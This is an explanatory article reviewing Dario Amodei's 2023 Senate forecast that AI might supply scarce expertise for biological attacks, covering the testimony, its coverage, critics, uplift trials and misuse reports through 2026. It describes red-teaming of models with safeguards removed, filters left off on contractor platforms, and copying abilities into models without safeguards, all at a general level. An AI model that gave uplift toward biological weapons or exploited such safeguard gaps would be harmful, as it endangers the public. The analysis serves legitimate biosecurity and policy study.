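# Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate forecast on AI and biological attacks, and how it has held up

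## What Amodei told the Senate in July 2023

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a United States Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI systems might be able to supply the expert knowledge that most people lack and would need to carry out a large-scale biological attack. Biological weapons are hard to make partly because some of the necessary knowledge is scarce, and an AI system that provided it on request would weaken that protection. As of early December 2026, the period he named has ended on one reading and has a few weeks left on another, so his forecast can now be compared with what happened.

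Amodei had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before he co-founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Axios (2023), previewing the hearing that morning, described Anthropic as a self-described AI safety and research company that had taken longer than rivals to release products. Anthropic had released Claude 2 to American users that month, and Amodei agreed at the hearing that Google's reported $300 million for a stake of at least 10 percent sounded "broadly correct". The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, as chair and Josh Hawley of Missouri as the senior Republican. Two academics testified beside Amodei, all three under oath. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning, and Stuart Russell of the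 University of California, Berkeley, had spent a decade on the problem of keeping AI under human control. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, reminded the senators that all three witnesses had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

*Uplift* is the extra ability a person gains from an AI system compared with the internet and other ordinary sources. Amodei warned about uplift at the hearing, though he did not use the word. *Guardrails* are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. *Red teaming* means having experts probe a model to find out what harmful help it can give. Anthropic had just spent six months doing this with biosecurity specialists when Amodei testified.

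### The claim on paper, aloud and under questioning

Amodei (2023) stated his forecast most carefully in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, which sorted the risks of AI into short-term, medium-term and long-term and put the misuse of biology in the medium-term group. He wrote that certain steps in using biology to do harm require specialist knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". He wrote that extending the trend to the systems Anthropic expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", AI would be able to fill in "all the missing pieces". This "could greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for a large-scale attack.

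That passage, the only one on biology, is the most exact statement of the forecast, and it is heavily hedged. An extrapolation *suggests* a *risk* that systems will *be able* to do something that *could* widen a group of people. Elsewhere in the document Amodei wrote more loosely. He began by promising to discuss "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security" over the next two to three years, with no mention of guardrails. A few paragraphs later he wrote that progress in science and engineering would enlarge the set of people "who can wreak havoc".

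In his opening statement, Amodei kept the references to a substantial risk, the missing pieces and two to three years, but dropped the clause about guardrails. He also replaced the sentence about technical capability with a reference to AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". Enabling an attack still only means making it possible, so this changed the tone more than the meaning. Dropping the guardrails clause was a bigger change, because the warning was no longer limited to what would happen without safeguards. Amodei then described Anthropic's own mitigations and said that "private action is not enough", so an attentive senator could have inferred the condition. He also explained why the missing pieces mattered, calling the scarcity of this knowledge "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks".

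Amodei restated the forecast several times during questioning. When Blumenthal asked whether countermeasures to dangerous AI were within human reach, Amodei mentioned the biological risks that "are likely to come in 2 to 3 years" and put the risks from truly autonomous models somewhat later. "Likely" sounds stronger than "substantial risk", but it probably shouldn't be read as a probability above one half. He was referring back to his testimony in passing, and he said that the risks were likely to come, not that all the missing pieces were likely to be filled in. He used the same interval in an exchange with Hawley about Taiwan, where he contrasted "2 to 3 years for some of these very scary applications" with the five or seven years it might take to move chip production to the United States.

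Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two recommendations. Amodei asked for testing, said there was not much time, and named years to focus attention on the biological danger: "I would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024." *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), an independent transcript published four days later, has the same years. Most readers will take them as a forecast, and although Amodei might have meant "target" as a deadline for legislation, since he had just said that whatever Congress did had to happen fast, "some chance of 2024" fits the arrival of a danger much better. In his next sentence he restated his earlier condition more roughly, saying that without something in place to restrain what AI systems can be used for, "we're going to have a really bad time".

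In a discussion of open-weight models (models whose parameters are published, so the developer cannot monitor or withdraw them; the senators and witnesses said "open source"), Amodei spoke of "2 to 3 years for the frontier models for the biorisks", so his forecast applied only to the most advanced systems. He considered the risks of the open models released up to then "relatively limited" and gave no year in which open models would become dangerous, though he thought they were on a very dangerous path.

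### Five parts and two calendars

It helps to split the forecast into a capability, the people who gain it, a condition, a date and a probability.

| Part | Written testimony | Opening statement | Answers to senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI able to fill in all the missing pieces | The same | Not restated; only "biorisks" and "very scary applications" |
| Who gains it | A wider range of actors with the "technical capability" to attack | "Many more actors", now able to carry out attacks | Not stated |
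| Condition | Appropriate guardrails and mitigations are absent | None | Nothing in place to restrain AI (closing warning only) |
| Date | 2 to 3 years | 2 to 3 years | 2 to 3 years; also 2025 and 2026, with "some chance of 2024" |
| Probability | "Substantial risk" | "Substantial risk" | "Likely to come"; "some chance" for 2024 |

Only the written passage has all five elements. Amodei repeated the date most often and most consistently. He was vaguest about the people. He never said how many "many more" would be or how much training they would already have, and a forecast about doctoral students in biology is very different from one about the general public. He also never gave a number for the probability.

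Every version of Amodei's forecast is about what people would be able to do. He did not predict that anyone would carry out an attack, or estimate how many people would want to. Ability can spread for years without anyone using it, so a period with no AI-assisted attack is consistent with everything he said or wrote on the subject. Many later discussions of the forecast depend on this point.

Amodei's forecast can be dated in two ways. Two to three years from the hearing is 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026, a window that has closed. The years he named give a longer window, from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2026, which closes at the end of this month. He also gave a smaller chance to 2024. Under either window, the forecast is about when AI systems have the stated capability, so a system that had it in time would count even if someone first used it in 2028.

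### How the claim changed in retelling

Blumenthal shortened Amodei's forecast before Amodei had spoken. He had read the written statements, and in his opening remarks he told the witnesses that "a number of you have put the timeline at 2 years" for some of the most severe biological dangers, adding that it might be less. He dropped the outer limit of three years and the language of risk. He also attributed the two-year figure to several witnesses, though only Amodei had given it. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, gave no two-year date for biology; he thought the use of AI as a deliberately harmful tool "already a possibility with present systems". Russell's written passage on biosecurity has no date.

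Later in the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal grouped the biological danger with "superhuman AI", which he said was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei again separated the two, giving different timings for biological risks and autonomous models. The next day's press release from Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reported the part of his answer about autonomous models but left out the part about biology.

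News reports that gave a date tended to lead with the near end of Amodei's range. The Washington Post's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* (2023), which the Indianapolis business paper IBJ carried under the same title, reported Amodei's fear that AI could be used to create dangerous viruses and other bioweapons "in as little as two years". Much further down, the article gives the interval as two or three years. The phrase is a defensible description of the lower bound, but a reader who stopped after the first few paragraphs would have come away with a two-year forecast. The Washington Times (2023) opened by saying that new AI tools "will fuel" the spread of bioweapons, which turns a risk into a certainty. It then reported the two-to-three-year claim accurately and also quoted Blumenthal's two years. Fox News served its readers best by quoting the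 key spoken sentence in full, after opening with AI "just a few years away" from giving bad actors the capacity to attack.

Other accounts left out the date. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (Bartz, 2023) called the danger "medium-term" without saying how long that was. It quoted Amodei on what current tools could do but cut the words "incompletely and unreliably", and it joined parts of two sentences into a single quotation that omitted the "substantial risk". It also described the people who would benefit as "otherwise unskilled", which is more definite than anything Amodei said. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) also mentioned the medium term but not the years. *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, went furthest in the opposite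 direction from Blumenthal, listing bioweapons among the "longer-term risks", a category Amodei had reserved for something else.

None of the press reports attached the guardrails condition to the forecast, although the Post quoted a version of the closing warning about having nothing in place. Reporters are not much to blame, because they were covering what Amodei said aloud, and he had left the condition out.

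### What he wanted Congress to do

Amodei offered the forecast in support of three requests. He wanted the United States to secure the AI supply chain, including chipmaking machines, chips, and the trained models on company servers, which thieves could copy. He wanted a testing and auditing regime that would require new and more powerful models to pass safety tests during development and again before release, with priority given to national security risks such as the misuse of biology. And because the science of testing AI was, in his words, "in its infancy", he wanted public money for measurement. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, oversee the work. The first and third requests supported the second, because control of the supply chain would let the country regulate its own companies strictly without losing its lead, and better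 measurement would help define what the rules require.

Amodei repeatedly asked for testing, the request most closely tied to his forecast. A law requiring developers to prove their models safe before release would have pushed them to build guardrails, which Amodei assumed would be absent in the written version of the forecast. He told Hawley he was "very agnostic" about whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as it happened quickly. He also wrote that, given how hard AI systems were to control, rigorous standards might bring "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

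## The reasoning behind the forecast and the first objections

Amodei used his forecast to ask Congress to accept a possible slowdown of the whole AI industry. He based the forecast on a red-teaming study that Anthropic had just finished, which showed what models could do in mid-2023, and on an extrapolation from the growth of computing, from which he estimated two to three years. He told the senators little about the study and skipped some steps of the extrapolation, and most of the objections that autumn were about what he left out.

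### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a blog post published the day after the hearing, outlines the study. Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who questioned its model through a private interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that cover the public version. This was the right version to test, because the written forecast was about what AI could do without guardrails. Although the study ran for six months, 150 hours is only a little under four weeks of full-time work for one person.

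The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers. Such answers were infrequent in most of the areas the experts tried, but not in all of them, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with the internet alone, and could also let that person do things they otherwise couldn't. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that the danger might arrive in two to three years "rather than five or more". It also reported that training changes and filters had made harmful output harder to get, and that it had added both to its public model.

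In December, Rocco Casagrande gave a Senate forum on AI more detail about the testing, which Anthropic had approached his biosecurity firm to do (Casagrande, 2023, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*). He said his team had written several dozen questions about the knowledge a weapon-maker would need and put each one to the models at least ten times, because answers vary from one attempt to the next. The models answered almost all of the questions correctly at least some of the time, and some critical ones nearly always, but they also made frequent mistakes and invented things. Occasional correct answers are of limited use to someone who can't tell which ones are correct, so the forecast depended heavily on the errors becoming rarer.

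Neither account of the red teaming includes a comparison with people using a search engine. Anthropic called such a comparison "a very important experiment" and listed it as future work. The judgement "likely small today" therefore came from people who had watched the model work but had not measured uplift.

### From chips to biological skill

In his written testimony, Amodei said that one can roughly measure the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He gave a growth rate for each but did not multiply them. A doubling every two years is a factor of about 1.4 a year, so his figures work out as follows.

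| Input | Growth in one year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2–5x | 4–25x | 8–125x |
| Speed of chips | 1.4–2x | 2–4x | 2.8–8x |
| Algorithms | 2x | 4x | 8x |
| All three multiplied | about 6–20x | 32–400x | about 180–8,000x |

The highest figure for three years is 250 times the lowest figure for two. Such a wide range matters less to a dated forecast than it appears to, because skill doesn't grow in proportion to these inputs. Amodei touched on this in August 2023 on Dwarkesh Patel's interview programme, the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said that measures of practical performance were going up "relatively linearly". If performance rises linearly while inputs multiply, each doubling of inputs adds a roughly similar amount of performance. His figures amount to between 5 and 8.6 doublings over two years and between 7.5 and 13 over three. That is a much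 narrower range, but nobody knew how much biological skill each doubling would add.

The first gap in the argument is that the three growth rates measure what goes into training, and none of them is about biology. The forecast assumes that 5 to 13 more doublings would make models reliable on the particular questions they were getting wrong. Amodei said more about this to Patel than he had to the senators. He said the trend from earlier models to the best ones showed "every sign" of a real problem in two or three years. He had also seen abilities arrive abruptly before, as when OpenAI's GPT-3 learned arithmetic. He agreed when Patel suggested that a model might go from getting something right one time in a hundred to one time in ten.

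Gryphon had measured part of this trend. With the developers' help, Casagrande's team tested versions that simulated how the models had performed several months or a year earlier, using more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times. These versions did significantly worse. This supports the assumption better than anything in Amodei's testimony, though it covers a year at most and he was projecting two or three years ahead. Casagrande thought the change could come even sooner, and wrote that if his team had done the study a year later, models that could truly aid misuse might already have been available.

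The abruptness that worried Amodei also made the date harder to predict, because a trend line is a poor guide to when a sudden jump will come. He was candid about the uncertainty with Patel, who reminded him that he had co-written OpenAI's announcement that it would hold back GPT-2 for fear of misuse, a fear Patel called laughable in hindsight. Amodei replied that OpenAI had admitted at the time that it didn't know what was dangerous. He said he now had far more evidence but still wouldn't put the biological forecast at 100 percent: "It could be 50-50." He had not given the senators such a number. When Patel interviewed him again on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Amodei said the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", which is a large margin for a forecast of two to three years.

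The second gap is between biological skill and a working weapon. Even a model that answered every question correctly would make more people capable of an attack only if a lack of knowledge had been stopping them.

### Whether knowledge is the barrier

In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous technology blogger 1a3orn proposed two tests for claims of this kind. The substitution test is whether an AI model provides information that people can't easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. The blocker test is whether the lack of that information is a significant obstacle to making a biological weapon. 1a3orn illustrated the second test with the atomic bomb, arguing that censoring physics textbooks would do little to stop people from building one because the chief obstacle is getting refined uranium.

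In *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, an article for the news site Semafor, Matsakis (2023) raised an objection of the first kind, that there was too little evidence that language models would raise the risk, especially compared with a search engine. Analysts at Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, looked at the tools of autumn 2023 and judged that malicious people could already reach the information they needed without AI. Amodei accepted the comparison with a search engine as a test. He told Patel that he wasn't particularly worried by alarming answers that anyone could find on Google, and that they distracted people from the real danger. His claim was about the pieces that Google doesn't supply, and he and CSET disagreed about the facts on those.

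An *uplift trial* can settle this by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. The RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, ran one with Gryphon's help, in which teams of similar experience planned an attack on paper. Casagrande said in December that, according to the preliminary result, the teams with a model planned the operational side significantly better, but the scientific side of their plans was not significantly different. Amodei's missing pieces were scientific, so this early result gave no sign that the models of 2023 were supplying them. Casagrande cautioned that there were few teams, and suggested that the models made too many errors to support a long scientific plan, or that the participants didn't yet know how to use them well. He also said that nobody had run a comparison large enough to show how much the models helped, though larger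 trials came later.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, raised the second kind of objection. She had interviewed veterans of the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, and concluded that such programmes were held back by the difficulty of acquiring *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to put into words. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she described a Soviet facility whose recruits, already leading scientists in their field, needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from experienced people from another facility. American veterans, who had started with no such teachers, told her it had taken them about two decades. Civilian scientists face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. One visiting researcher spent a year in a New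 York laboratory learning a single technique, succeeded there, and then couldn't repeat it at home in Belgium.

She also argued that no one person has all the skills a weapon requires, so a group has to assemble specialists and get them to share what they know. Secrecy makes this harder because it keeps people apart. She told Matsakis that an AI model might one day replace some of the specialists' work but couldn't replicate the hands-on part. She also said that people tend to project new technologies forward as though progress were "linear and straightforward" and forget the difficulties users face. In a summary of her views, George Mason University (2024) added that new tools create new problems that take expertise to solve.

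Amodei told Patel that some of the missing pieces were "implicit knowledge" found in no textbook, such as how to tell what went wrong when a procedure fails. He and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley both thought that the scarcity of such knowledge protected the public, but they disagreed about whether a model trained on text could supply it. People can write some of it down as advice of the form "if this happens, try that", and scientists trade such advice in online forums. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a 2023 paper on AI and biological misuse, gave this as a reason tacit knowledge might become less of a hurdle, but added that the effect on people with little laboratory experience "remains uncertain". Anthropic later made a similar case, describing advanced models as a possible source of "otherwise tacit and inaccessible knowledge".

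Casagrande had some evidence on this point from a colleague with postdoctoral experience, who found that the models could troubleshoot common problems in the colleague's own specialty at a postdoctoral level. Casagrande told Matsakis that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science. But a test of written answers can't show whether a novice could carry out the advice, which was Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's concern. Her evidence has limits too, because it comes mostly from state programmes of decades ago, and a group planning one attack may not need everything an army needs. She accepted that much depends on what people already know. Acquiring the skills might be impossible for someone with no background in biology, and a working biologist would need less time, though it could still take years. Her objection is strong if Amodei's forecast was about the general public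 and weaker if it was about trained scientists, and he had never said which he meant.

### Evidence that outsiders could not check

1a3orn mainly objected to the state of the evidence. The blogger checked every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and found no experiment that passed the substitution test. In the most-cited experiment, students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemics, but no comparison group used a search engine. The best evidence came from Anthropic, which had published its conclusions without the data. 1a3orn asked what "small" meant, and whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same information online.

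Readers replied under the post that the policy paper explicitly stopped short of claiming that existing models were too risky. One added that a model good enough to help substantially with curing cancer would probably help with bioterrorism too. This is a reasonable argument for worrying about later models, but it doesn't address the blocker test.

Anthropic withheld the details as "highly sensitive", and a list of the points where a model helps most would be useful to an attacker. Amodei offered private briefings to any senator, and Anthropic was sharing its findings with officials and other developers. This justifies withholding the questions and answers, but not the number of questions, the error rates or the comparison with older models. Casagrande's December statement shows that Anthropic could safely have released some of this information in July.

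The secrecy mattered more because Anthropic was asking for rules that would govern its own market. On 29 October 2023, Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to serve the companies it covers. Futurism reported that he considered control of AI by a few powerful companies a far bigger threat than the catastrophes they warned of. In the same post, which DailyAI reproduced, he feared that regulation would wipe out open-source AI. Meta published open-weight models, so it also had a stake in the argument.

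The senators had raised the same worry before LeCun. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Hawley calls control of the technology by a handful of companies and governments "a huge, huge problem", and Blumenthal warns that agencies often become captive to the industries they regulate. A commercial interest doesn't make a forecast false, and Amodei asked for tests by third parties and government experts, which would have let outsiders check his claims. But until such tests existed, the public had to take his reading of the evidence largely on trust.

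### What policymakers did

Officials were already concerned before the hearing. Amodei cited similar warnings that RAND's chief executive had given the Senate in March. On 21 July, four days before he testified, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including security testing for biological and cyber risks. The day after the hearing, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced a trade body called the Frontier Model Forum. Confino (2023) reported for Fortune that they meant to use it to help shape new rules.

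President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. Matsakis described its biological part as directing the government to create guardrails against using AI to engineer dangerous biological materials. The order required developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results. The reporting threshold, measured in training computation, was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also commissioned a study of how AI could increase biological risk and called for a system to screen orders of synthetic DNA. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions".

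The testimony doesn't deserve credit for any of this, because Anthropic had been briefing officials before the hearing and other people were giving similar warnings. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes Casagrande briefing White House officials in person. Amodei also didn't get what he had asked for, since neither the commitments nor the order required companies to pass a safety test before releasing a model. The Trump administration later revoked the order and, as The Jerusalem Post reported, cut the White House biosecurity team. That team had grown to as many as 30 people by the end of Biden's term, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper reported in August 2026 that the White House was working to strengthen its biological defences again, partly out of fear of AI.

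## What tests and misuse reports showed by the end of 2026

OpenAI and RAND each reported the results of an uplift trial early in 2024. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with internet access alone in a trial of 100 people, and RAND completed the exercise whose preliminary result Casagrande had described. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI found at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain in accuracy, and RAND found no significant difference in how viable the attack plans were. Both tested models of the kind Amodei had called incomplete and unreliable, so the results have little bearing on his forecast for 2025 and 2026.

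### Knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio introduced in 2025, is probably the closest thing to a public test of knowledge about the missing pieces Amodei described. Its questions are about what to do when virology experiments go wrong. According to Ho and Berg (2025) in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, SecureBio intended the answers to be impossible to find online, and the questions often rely on tacit knowledge. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialities. The score looks low partly because a question can have several right answers, and the standard marking gives no credit for finding only some of them.

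Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported that Claude went from below the expert average to comfortably above it within a year. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 56 percent for Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released to a limited group the same month, scored about 54 percent and beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. These results fall inside both forecast windows. They support Amodei's assumption that models would become much better at specialised questions, although a model that still misses nearly half of them can mislead someone who can't check its answers.

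Models can also do some of the work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests them on tasks that need both biology and software skills, and the leading models match or exceed experts. In one demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully.

AI models also help beginners, at least with computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a trial with eight sets of such tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the paper on that trial, reports that beginners with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than beginners with only the internet. That figure appears to be an odds ratio. Average accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a factor of roughly three and a half. The one exception was a long-form virology task, where the group with models scored slightly lower than the group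 without (0.53 against 0.58). This complicates the finding, because a long task resembles planning an attack more than a set of short questions does.

Ho and Berg thought low scores on such tests were good evidence that a model adds little danger. They found high scores hard to interpret, because benchmarks "practically always fail to reflect the complexities of the real world". They gave the most weight to the virology test, but still doubted that one could infer uplift from it.

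### Planning

In an Anthropic test, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People who had Claude Opus 4 made substantially fewer critical mistakes, and Anthropic reported that they scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group. That group scored 25 percent, so the group with Opus 4 would have scored about 63 percent.

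This was the strongest sign of uplift so far, but outsiders could not tell how much it meant. Anthropic had not published the grading scheme, and had set a fivefold improvement as the threshold for significant additional risk. Ho and Berg pointed out that five times 25 percent is 125 percent, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100, and Anthropic had not disclosed the range. They accepted that some secrecy protects the public, but thought public safety could not explain omissions like this one. They also suggested that AI companies have an incentive to understate biological risk, since reporting it brings extra safety work, whereas LeCun had suspected an incentive to overstate it.

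The trial contributed to a decision that people often cite as proof that the forecast came true. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections that includes filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called the step precautionary and provisional, saying that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". It could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background make such weapons. A company that acts when it can't rule out a danger will usually act before the danger arrives, so May 2025 can't be taken as the date the capability appeared. Ho and Berg considered the decision largely justified, even though they thought the existing tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons.

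OpenAI expected to reach a similar point. In June 2025 it warned that some successors of its o3 model would probably reach the "high" level of biological risk in its own safety framework (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI feared what it called "novice uplift".

By June 2026 Anthropic had somewhat stronger evidence, but still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophe. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having that ability because the model gave specific, actionable information that could save even experts substantial time.

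Anthropic classed Claude Opus 5 the same way in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gives "limited" uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability.

In the Mythos 5 planning trial, each of five teams had a biologist with a doctorate, an operational expert and a skilled user of AI models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift from the model at most stages, but Anthropic's stress tests found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic described an internet-only comparison group for a parallel chemistry trial but not for this one, so there is no baseline for the teams' ratings. The trial also can't show what the general public could do, because every team included someone with a doctorate.

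In a separate exercise on a defensive problem in plant biology, six biologists each worked with an AI expert for 16 hours. Three were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams is a very small sample, but the result is what one would expect if a model were supplying scarce expertise. The generalists were trained scientists, though, and Anthropic found that getting the best scientific work out of its models still took substantial expertise.

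SecureBio reached a similar view of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested with OpenAI's biological content filters off. Its scientists found "meaningful expert uplift" but still had to make up for the model's weak judgement.

### Laboratory work

Anthropic ran a pilot in 2024 in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. The pilot showed no uplift from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left the model little room to help. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people thought, but the pilot was too small and its tasks too simple to settle the question.

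*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, the trade body that Anthropic had helped to found. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to both AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus, with goals but no instructions. The models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ran without safety filters.

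Four people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five people without them (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few people finishing, the trial was too small to show much. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4 percent with models and 18.8 percent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters in a companion study had also expected more success and more uplift, predicting rates of 27 percent with models and 12 percent without.

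Partial progress is more informative. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8 percent of that group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they added after seeing the results. They estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would be a slight hindrance, to 2.62. This is consistent with a real benefit, but probably not a very large one, for beginners using mid-2025 models.

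The details give some support to both sides of the argument over tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those with models thought less of them as the weeks went on. The models also frequently gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks. These results fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that a text-based assistant can't replace hands-on learning. But more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. Brent and McKelvey argued in a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier could create a false sense of security. One of their examples was a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the chemistry for a bomb, though his success doesn't show that biology is equally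 easy to learn.

Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not require participants to obtain materials, so completing their tasks falls well short of making a weapon. Ho and Berg had warned that laboratory trials could overstate uplift for this reason, or understate it because real attackers might have more time and determination. The participants were also beginners, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

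Few of the trials fall squarely inside the narrower forecast window.

| Trial | Work tested | Models | July 2025 to July 2026 | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and RAND, early 2024 | Written tasks | Models of 2023 | Before | Before |
| Anthropic pilot, 2024 | Laboratory | A version of Claude | Before | Before |
| Anthropic trial, 2025 | Planning | Claude Opus 4 | Before | Inside |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory | Mid-2025 models | Last four weeks inside | Inside |
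| Anthropic trial, 2026 | Planning | Claude Mythos 5 | Inside | Inside |

The largest laboratory trial therefore used models about a year older than Mythos 5. No trial of similar size with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

### Guardrails and open-weight models

Trials of models without safeguards come closest to the conditions of Amodei's written forecast, but the public mostly uses models with safeguards. Those safeguards vary in how well they work. On *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests and answer harmless ones, the best models refuse more than 90 percent of the high-risk requests. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 percent of the high-risk requests and answered 99 percent of the harmless ones.

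Companies have also left gaps in their own safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that its blocking filters had not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, which was most of the first year of ASL-3. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, though the gap doesn't show that any of them sought dangerous help.

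There is little public evidence about open-weight models. In June 2025 Ho and Berg found no information on whether Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral, which all publish open-weight models, had tested for biological risk.

The gap between open and closed models also seems to be short. *BioTIER* cites a May 2026 article by Epoch AI whose title puts it at four months. If biological skill follows the same pattern, open models would have matched Opus 4 by about the autumn of 2025, inside both windows. That is a big assumption, since a general lag may not hold for a specialised skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that developers who train a model on Claude's answers can copy dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses of doing this, but its point about safeguards doesn't depend on who they are.

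### Real use

The same September 2026 report contains five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support developing biological weapons. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence about its own platform. It dated four of the cases to May 2026, inside both windows. The fifth involved Claude Opus 5, whose system card came out in July, so it may fall just after the narrower window closed.

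In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for altering a virus at a military research institute. The company investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. The filters limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In the third, someone used Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application for virus research in about an hour. The last two cases concerned toxins. That work went ahead mostly unblocked because Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices from making known weapons, and this was novel research by experts.

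Anthropic did not claim that any of these people meant harm, and all five lines of work could have had legitimate uses. The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is misleading because Anthropic had not established what the researchers intended and had let much of the work through. The newspaper did explain that Anthropic withheld names partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims.

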